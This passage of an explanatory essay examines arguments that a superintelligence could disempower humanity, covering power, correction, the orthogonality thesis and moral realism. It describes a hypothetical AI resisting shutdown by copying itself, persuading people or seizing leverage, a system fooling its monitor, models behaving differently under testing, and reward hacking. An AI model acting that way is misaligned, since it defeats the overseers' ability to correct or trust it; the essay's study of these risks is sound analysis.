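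The difference between "will" and "could" is large. Suppose a reader treats the five premises as predictions and gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She thinks each step is likely but should still expect the overall prediction to fail, although a one-in-three chance of losing humanity's future would be ample reason to worry.

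Premises 2, 3 and 4 are about goals, which the next three sections cover. Premises 1 and 5 are about what the system could do and what people could do about it.

### From ability to power

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on human decisions about forests, roads and hunting. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. Rendall and colleagues think people could no more control a superintelligence determined to thwart them than gorillas could control humans or small children could control an adult.

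The comparison between humans and gorillas is good evidence that thinking can matter more than strength, but it is a poor way to predict how much power a superintelligence would have over people. A person alone in a forest with no tools has very little power over a gorilla. Human power comes only partly from individual intelligence, because it also depends on large groups and on knowledge that took thousands of generations to accumulate. AI is still a concern, since a language model learns from much of that knowledge in training and many copies of it can run at once.

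A more important difference is that gorillas didn't make people. Gorillas never chose what our ancestors learned, tested them before releasing them, or owned everything they needed to stay alive, whereas developers do roughly these things with AI systems. People can also foresee the problem and pass laws about it, and they may have something to offer in a bargain. Gorillas survive in some places largely because people there want them to, so even if the comparison were perfect, the outcome would still depend on what the more powerful side wanted.

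Among people, intelligence is a weak guide to power. The best mathematicians, for example, rarely run countries. Premise 1 partly avoids this problem because it covers persuasion and planning, which politicians need. But Champion, the hypothetical system that narrowly beat the best person at every task, would probably win only slightly more negotiations than the best human diplomat, which is a long way from deciding what happens in the world. Premise 1 is much more plausible for a system that greatly outperforms people.

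Even a system with a huge lead would have to wait for physical processes. Suppose a research project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the thinking to about a day and a half, but the experiments would still take six years. To finish sooner, the system would have to choose better experiments, run more of them at once, or replace some with simulations.

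Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point, that even the most brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they have much effect. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that such speculation might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence about what a superintelligence could do, including confidence that it would defeat any particular defence.

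A system might not have to overcome many of these obstacles, because people may hand it power. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems already trade stocks and operate military drones, and that they might eventually outnumber people. Human institutions offer some protection, since an AI system can't hold public office. But if a minister can't follow the system's analysis and signs whatever it recommends, the system makes the decisions anyway.

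Bales points out that if several AI systems compete for power, people might form alliances with some against others. Even less sophisticated systems under human control could narrow the gap. But the AI systems might cooperate with each other against people. Which happens depends partly on whether people have anything to offer as allies, and on whether AI systems can make reliable agreements more easily with each other than with people.

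Experts disagree about how much power superior ability would bring. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' published views into three groups, though they acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry and that many experts hedge.

| Doctrine | Would the most advanced AI bring overwhelming power? | Would people keep control of it? |
|---|---|---|
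| Dominance | Yes, for whoever builds it first | Yes, its operators would |
| Extinction | Yes | No |
| Replacement | No, though it could do most human work | Generally yes |

People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about premise 1 but disagree about control. Someone who wants to win a race to superintelligence therefore can't easily dismiss the danger by saying that intelligence doesn't bring power, because that would also remove their reason to race.

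### Whether powerful AI would disempower people

Even if AI systems became very powerful, people wouldn't necessarily lose power. Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with her life, and her patients can do more with theirs. But one side has power over another only if the other is subject to it. The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with many goals. This is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, but showing that people would lose out takes a further argument.

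Bales considers three ways in which they might:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over her players, but she doesn't dominate them if they agree to it and she uses it for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
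- **Disenfranchisement:** AI systems, not people, determine how civilisation develops.

Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own. People could still live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Whether this counts as disempowerment is debatable, and many people would probably accept it if the alternative were extinction.

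An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales observes that these motives apply only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system below the zone couldn't control people, while one above it might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. A superintelligence could well be above the zone, particularly if it had robots.

That would not make people safe, because a system could harm them without controlling them, for example by taking the land and energy they need. Bales thinks whether a system would do this depends largely on how broad its goals are. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for the world's resources. A system trying to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could always use more of them.

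Force might also be a bad strategy. Countries often trade for what others produce instead of invading, since war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. If an AI system attacked people, they might retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But trade wouldn't guarantee that people kept their power, since a rich trading partner can use economic pressure to get its way.

Bales concludes that the question is unsettled. He thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unbounded goals, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky envision. But he calls the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

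His doubts apply to AI in general, including whether it will ever become that capable. Anyone who asks what would happen if superintelligence arrived has already assumed that it would be far more capable than people, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about its goals and whether people could correct them.

### Why correction would be difficult

A supervisor can redo a worker's task, check the result, or watch how the worker does it. Nobody could supervise a superintelligence by redoing its work, since it would be better than everyone at the task. Checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Few important decisions can be checked so easily. If a system proposed a thirty-year plan for the economy, people might have to wait decades for the results, and even then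 they wouldn't know how an alternative would have turned out.

Watching the system work would help only if people could understand its stated reasons and trust that they were the real ones. Singh explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that people may be unable to evaluate a much more capable system's reasoning or notice when the system departs from their intentions. Researchers call the problem of supervising and controlling such systems superalignment.

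AI developers have not solved alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Both are well informed, and their employers would benefit from a more reassuring answer. Their statements are evidence that developers are unprepared, but not that the problem has no solution.

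People can supervise others who know more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can get a second opinion or compare hospitals' death rates. These methods require independent experts and many similar cases. For a superintelligence, the independent expert would probably have to be another AI system, which might share the first one's faults. A record of past cases would help people catch ordinary mistakes, but it would contain no earlier successful takeover to learn from.

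Pachocki has suggested building automated AI researchers to work on alignment while people stay involved. This could help if the systems become good at research before they become dangerous. But, as with Good's docile machine, people would have to trust the systems' work on alignment before knowing whether the systems themselves were aligned.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to rely on switching the system off as a last resort, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any aim. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself online, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain leverage. It could also send its code to a foreign government and promise to help that government dominate the world. Some of these options have practical limits. For instance, copies of a very large model could run only where many specialised chips were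 available. But people would have to block every route to be sure of switching the system off.

People might also have a working off switch but be unable to use it. If hospitals, power stations and food deliveries all depended on the system, switching it off could kill many people, and politicians would have strong reasons to put up with a system they distrusted. This could happen without a sudden takeover. Amadori and colleagues describe versions of the extinction doctrine in which people gradually give up control as AI replaces them throughout the economy and politics.

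Premise 5 is still too strong, because whether people could correct a superintelligence depends partly on its goals. A system that wanted people to find and fix its mistakes could make correction easier, although Altman and Brockman worry that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control. The premise is most convincing for a system that resists correction. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, and they report that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice the misalignment in time. Current models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they can, so good test results are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem.

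### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument works only if "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, they don't together support the conclusion.

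Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that seized the world's electricity to improve its play would have to think like the general, because it would have to reason about things outside the game. But an agent that can do that can also ask whether chess is worth playing. For example, an adult playing a child might let the child win, or stop the game to deal with something more important.

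Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligent system that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

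They consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so reflection couldn't improve a system's goals. The other is to claim that a system might recognise the right goal but have no motivation to pursue it. They think both claims would need a substantial defence. But they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage, so they are disputing one argument for danger, not arguing that AI is safe.

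In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but he doesn't expect this to change them very often. Suppose a system that wants as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should usually keep its present goal.

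Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the system and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The system would then change its goal because doing so would preserve more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but would be too intelligent to believe it. AlphaGo+++ could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins at Go", it might correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad.

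This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the system's goals. Häggström admits that his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. He doubts this but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also assumes that the system has one clear, stable final goal. People often lack one, which he attributes to confusion, and it isn't obvious that an AI system trained on human writing would be less confused. A system without a stable goal might revise its goals more often, though not necessarily for the better.

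One can answer the charge that the argument changes its subject more simply by keeping the usual definition of superintelligence throughout, since it already covers reasoning about ethics. An anthropologist may be able to predict exactly what a village will consider sacrilege without sharing its religion. Similarly, a system could be better than every philosopher at working out what morality requires and still not care. With the same definition throughout, premises 1 and 2 would be about the same kind of ability, so the argument would be valid. Müller and Cannon can still deny premise 2 by arguing that a system this good at moral reasoning would come to have better goals, but they would then be disputing whether the premise is true rather than what "intelligence" means.

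### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

Podcast interviews offer some evidence of which steps people dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and break the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

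The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%, as contradictory. Koçak and colleagues then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

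| Type of premise | Share of the premises in each pair, on average | Share of root disagreements, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists therefore disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how it will affect the world, and much less about whether extinction would be bad. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the models had to infer some unstated premises. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts spent months discussing their differences, reached a similar conclusion.

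They did not sort the disagreements by the five premises above, but the most common arguments are easy to match to them. Fourteen pessimistic chains of reasoning involved a misaligned superintelligence whose goals had no place for people, which combines premises 3 and 4. Another 11 held that technology would outpace human oversight, which supports premise 5. Six optimistic chains held that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to harm people, because people design it and it didn't evolve. This challenges the premises about goals. Ten other optimistic chains held that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That doesn't contradict any of the five premises, so these optimists could accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but not expect it soon.

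The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree mainly about who would hold power and whether people could correct mistakes. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and new methods to spread quickly, so that nobody gains a lasting decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and he stresses that there would be no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

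Both positions depend on strong assumptions. LeCun's assistants would have to be trustworthy and at least as capable as the systems they guard against. Yampolskiy's standard is stricter than safety requires, since most bugs don't lead to catastrophe and people could fix many of them in time. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable.

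Definitions accounted for only about 4% of root disagreements about existential risk, but Müller and Cannon's worry about the word "intelligence" may still be relevant to the dispute. Across all the topics in the study, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and if both sides shared an ambiguous definition, comparing their arguments wouldn't reveal the ambiguity.

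## Whether great intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, including the goal of doing what is right. A superintelligence would be better than any philosopher at working out what is right. If that also led it to do what is right, people would have little reason to worry about its goals, but according to the thesis it might not.

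### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating pi to more and more decimal places.

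Bostrom thinks these examples sound absurd because people know only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their minds were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, avoiding injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

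The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

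The thesis is about which minds are possible. People often confuse it with the stronger claims that a superintelligence with bad goals would be no harder to build than one with good goals, and that any superintelligence actually built is likely to have bad goals. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a house with sloping floors is possible and may be easier to build than one with level floors, but most houses have fairly level floors because builders want them and inspectors check.

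Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He separately claims that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, but less obvious if the system learns from human writing.

### Whether such a mind could exist

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example by making it spend twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

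He begins with scientists, who have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who became a terrorist. These examples show that great intelligence, by human standards, doesn't guarantee decency, though a hand-picked list can't show whether the two tend to go together.

The main argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that ideally maximises whatever reward it is given. Any measurable goal can be turned into a reward, and AIXI works the same way whether the goal is curing diseases or making paperclips. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a designer with AIXI's powers trying to build the best physically possible agent for the same goal. If the designer succeeds, a real agent with that goal is possible.

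Armstrong points out that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have the goal, and so expects the designer to fail, must also believe some strange things. One is that a rich human society determined to achieve the goal itself could not do so. This is hard to believe about paperclips, since a whole country devoted to making them would presumably make a lot.

Armstrong then considers human-level systems that people might build. Some designs have a utility function, a separate component that scores outcomes, and a developer could replace it without changing the part that plans. People and neural networks have no such component, so he looks for other methods. He assumes that anyone who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal that some person has had. Those goals include the goals of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists.

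Armstrong extends the range of possible goals further by noting that people will do almost anything as a means to something else. A woman with a gun to her head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the threat doesn't make her less intelligent. A developer could build both the threat and the threatened agent into one system. A simple monitor would measure progress towards the goal, and an intelligent part would do whatever it took to avoid being erased by the monitor.

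But the intelligent part could also survive by fooling the monitor, much as a salesman whose job is at risk might invent sales. The cleverer the intelligent part is, the more easily it could do this, so the method is more convincing for human-level systems than for superhuman ones.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman systems. Under "incompleteness", people could not build a superintelligence with certain kinds of goal. Under "convergence", every superintelligence people built would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. But it would be reassuring only if the goals it ruled out were the dangerous ones, so optimists usually need convergence to be true.

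Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely because designers would fight it. A dictator who wanted a ruthless machine would try everything to stop it from becoming moral, and convergence requires that he and everyone like him fail, even if they know what to expect. Armstrong also asks why designers' mistakes would push systems towards a few goals rather than scatter them more widely. He finds incompleteness harder to rule out.

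His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle what each plan would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips, so the two together act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle or use it this way.

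One possible explanation is that the oracle would have good goals of its own and refuse to answer if it suspected that someone would use the answer to do harm. But then the ability to predict events would have to depend on having good goals, which would be surprising, since a weather model is equally useful to a lifeboat crew and a smuggler.

Armstrong claims only to have made his thesis more likely for systems that people could build, not to have proved it. He also expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals and have to work on the goals directly.

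### Belief and desire

The thesis fits well with the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Suppose two neighbours both believe that the river will flood tonight. One wants to keep her furniture and moves it upstairs, while the other wants the insurance money and leaves his where it is. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could acquire every true belief, including every true moral belief, without acquiring a new desire.

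Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if they are right. A moral belief might motivate a system somewhat while a desire overrode it. The system might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might work so differently from people that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires.

The suggestion that a system might never form moral beliefs is hard to apply to a superintelligence, since a system that outperforms everyone at ethical reasoning could hardly lack ordinary moral beliefs. Bostrom could reply that fully understanding moral facts takes a further faculty, and that a system could be superb at planning without it. Critics could then ask whether such a system really outperforms people at everything.

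### The argument from moral truth

Some philosophers think that a superintelligence would become good by discovering moral truths. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would be stronger than any conflicting one.

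The first premise is moral realism, and the third is motivational internalism. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he conceded that moral truths of this kind would defeat his reply to Müller and Cannon.

The argument that great intelligence brings good goals needs internalism, the view that believing an act is morally right gives an agent some motivation to do it. Häggström points out that AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go-playing superintelligence, could realise that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still not care. If the Ten Commandments were also the objectively true morality, the system would have one more true belief, but it would still need a reason to care about it.

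Each premise has many supporters, but fewer people accept all of them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a 2024 article by Dung, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral claims, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

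Many internalists also accept only a conditional version, such as that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Even without such a condition, premise 3 implies only some motivation. A man may sincerely think he ought to give his bonus to charity and feel a slight pull to do so, but still spend it on a sofa. The argument therefore also needs premise 4, which doesn't follow from internalism.

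Dung grants the strong version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. His test case is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it. She might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no pull to do what she says people ought to do.

Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but they deny that she is making sincere moral judgements. On some accounts, when she says "stealing is wrong" she means only that other people call it wrong. Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and we can't use it to predict how a very intelligent agent will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude only that it hadn't meant what it said.

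His reply shows that the realist argument depends on switching between two meanings of "discover". If discovering a moral truth means being able to give and defend the right answer, a superintelligence would certainly do that, but so would the amoralist, so motivation doesn't follow. If it means making a sincere judgement in the internalist's sense, motivation does follow, but great intelligence isn't enough for discovery.

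A realist could reply that the amoralist lacks some knowledge, so a system like her wouldn't really outperform people at every cognitive task. But superintelligence is defined by performance, and she is stipulated to perform superbly. To exclude her, the realist would have to show that not caring about morality makes an agent worse at something, and whether it does is partly an empirical question.

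### Whether learning to think involves learning to care

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores the possibility that an agent develops the capacity to respond well to evidence together with the capacity to respond well to ethically relevant facts, such as who would get hurt. In that case, removing the agent's ethical sensitivity could seriously damage its ability to respond to evidence. If developers instead added ethical sensitivity to an AI system that was already intelligent, somebody could presumably remove it without making the system less intelligent.

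Railton's main evidence comes from young children. An infant can't check that her eyes and ears are reliable before she relies on them, so she has to trust them at first and learn from her mistakes. He thinks she has to approach other people the same way, because an infant who trusted nobody without proof would never get the experience she needs to learn whom to trust. To predict what people will do, she also has to learn how things look from their point of view, which is much of what she needs to take their interests into account.

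Children seem to acquire these abilities early and without much teaching. In their second year, they try to help strangers finish a task that has gone wrong, without any reward. At three or four, they question rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Brain imaging suggests that adults make ethical judgements largely with the same network they use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking, although Railton thinks it is too early for a definitive picture.

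He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He concedes that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but says they exploit a community that others built. A group of only such people would probably be poor at gaining knowledge. Similarly, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that each kept it for their own advantage.

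Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and doesn't require moral reasoning to be independent of intelligence. A superintelligence might be the best at answering "What ought I to do?" yet have no motive to act on the answer. This is also a reply to Müller and Cannon, similar to Häggström's, because a system that wants only paperclips will rarely get more of them by adopting moral goals.

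But Dung's reply seems to answer only part of Railton's case. Dung assumes that the system already has a settled final goal when it becomes good at moral reasoning. The infants in Railton's argument have no such goal, since they become helpful while they are learning how the world works. Railton could accept that moral knowledge doesn't change an agent's goals once they are settled, and still think that agents usually become cooperative as they become intelligent.

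The evidence from infants may not carry over to machines, however. An infant depends on people who could stop helping her, whereas a language model receives its training text whether or not it cooperates with anyone. Cooperation within a group also doesn't imply kindness to outsiders. Thousands of copies of a system might share everything with one another without sharing anything with people. Kiener reports in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton is in any case mainly concerned with today's partially intelligent systems and doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

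Dung thinks critics can refute the orthogonality thesis only by showing that an agent needs certain final goals to acquire certain abilities. Training by reward gives him some reason to doubt that agents do. Developers can reward a system for almost anything they can measure, and the system can become very good at earning that reward even when the result is pointless, like the boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race.

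Dung calls it an open question whether developers could also train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using almost any reward. If only a few kinds of reward worked, general ability would put some limits on a system's goals. His argument also treats the reward as the system's goal, but in real models the two may differ. That possibility makes today's training weaker evidence for the thesis, though a difference wouldn't make the model's goals good.

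### Whether a system would have to work out its own goals

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is hard to specify. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. He also asks whether an object would still be a paperclip if the system had turned all the paper and people into paperclips, so that nobody could ever use it. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the system would have to learn what its goal was.

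It is unclear how any agent could learn a final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason must come from a deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

His solution is coherence, or how well an agent's beliefs and desires fit together. Suppose a woman wants a good life but has only a vague idea of what that would be. She tries to make the idea fit with everything else she knows and wants, and decides to leave her job at a bank and become a nurse. Coherence guides her choice without being a goal itself, and it's hard to say whether she has adopted a new goal or found a means to her old one.

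Petersen then argues that coherence would lead a superintelligence to ethics. He starts with agreement between an agent's present and future goals. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will cancel it when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, an agent has to treat its future self's goals as its own.

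Petersen thinks that because software can copy itself, a superintelligence would have no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. He argues that it would have no sharp line between its past self and its designers either. A coherent system would therefore take its designers' purposes into account and see that they wanted paperclips that people could use. Those purposes are connected to other people's, so the system would look for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks that this kind of reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning, and he compares it with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

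The weakest step in the argument is the one from an agent back to its designers. An agent has a reason to pass its goals on to its successors, since they can then help to achieve them, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of whatever produced it. For example, people who know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce can use contraception without being incoherent.

Coherence also doesn't rule out cruelty. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible. Such an agent might study everyone's goals carefully in order to frustrate them.

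Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be what he calls "superethical". He thinks simple goals may be an exception, since a developer might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists how any system could learn its final values as an unsolved problem.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) doubts that even an exact definition would keep a goal fixed. For example, scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so its meaning depends on a theory of light and time that could turn out to be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had left instructions to collect as much phlogiston as possible, people today would have to decide whether to give up, because phlogiston doesn't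 exist, or to work out what the chemist would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. A superintelligence might have to reinterpret its own goal in the same way, with results that nobody could predict.

Totschnig goes further and argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal needs support from some value. It would therefore keep its goal only if it found the goal valid in light of the values it recognised. He concludes that people needn't fear a superintelligence that mindlessly makes paperclips, but also can't hope for one that stays under their control.

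His point about meaning is more convincing than his point about justification, because an agent can know that its goal lacks a deeper justification and pursue it anyway. A mother may believe that she loves her children only because evolution made her that way, and this doesn't normally lead her to stop loving them. But the point about meaning supports his bad news better than his good news, because a change in how a system understands its goal need not be an improvement.

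Totschnig can reply that people sometimes change their deepest aims after thinking about them. Dung has two answers. First, a person's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up on reflection. Hunger strikers are at least a partial exception. Second, training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning, even if people's goals don't work that way. Dung's article doesn't address Petersen's coherence argument or Totschnig's point about meaning.

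Bostrom accepts that an agent might sometimes change its final goals on purpose. For example, its final goal might be to become an agent motivated by compassion. Developers could try to build a system that wants to improve its goals in this way, but they would have to choose that goal for it, since making the system intelligent wouldn't be enough.

### Whether the right morality would favour people

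Even if a superintelligence discovered the true morality and acted on it, people might not survive. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the system would turn their atoms into hedonium too.

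If people can still choose the system's values, Bostrom suggests a compromise. The system could convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave a small reserve, such as the Milky Way, for people and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be used for pleasure. A system that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism wouldn't make even this seemingly tiny concession, because a galaxy full of hedonium would contain far more pleasure than a galaxy full of people.

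Müller and Cannon admit that the true morality could require human extinction, but think it would then be odd to call extinction a "risk". Dung thinks that people probably ought not to resist in that case. They may be right about what people ought to do, but a system that did the right thing could still kill everyone, so its aims would conflict with human welfare.

Many moral views would protect people, including any view that always forbids killing the innocent. But anyone who expects moral truth to keep people safe has to assume that one of those views is correct, which adds a fifth premise to the four the realist argument already needs.

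### Which of the three claims survives

The possibility claim holds up in Armstrong's restricted form. Nobody has shown that a system needs good goals to be better than people at every cognitive task, and the amoralist seems perfectly conceivable. Some doubt remains, because Häggström's Tall Order might be true and Railton might have found a real connection. But even Petersen, who tried to make the best case for automatic ethics, thinks it more likely than not that a superintelligence wouldn't be automatically ethical.

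It is much less clear whether bad goals are as easy to build as good ones. Petersen's questions about staples apply at least as much to "make people happy", so good goals are no easier to write down than bad ones. But if Railton is right about learning, a system that learned among people might develop cooperative dispositions fairly naturally. The answer probably depends on how the system is built, and general arguments about minds can't settle it.

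The thesis doesn't directly support the claim that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for people, that doesn't imply a superintelligence would probably have a bad one, unless developers pick goals at random. Almost no possible sequence of letters makes a sentence, yet library books are full of sentences because people wrote them on purpose. Developers can't write a model's goals as directly as an author writes a sentence, but the likelihood of bad goals still depends on how much control developers have, which the thesis doesn't address.

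Häggström describes a position, which he credits to Armstrong, between orthogonality and convergence. Suppose a superintelligence revises its goals for a while and then settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is right, it could settle on only one. But there might also be a moderate number of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. Small differences in the system's early goals could then decide where it settled, just as rain falling on two sides of a mountain ridge can end up in different seas. Developers wouldn't have to get those early goals exactly right, but they would have to get them close enough for the system to settle on a goal that is good for people.

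## Whether training on human data gives a system human interests

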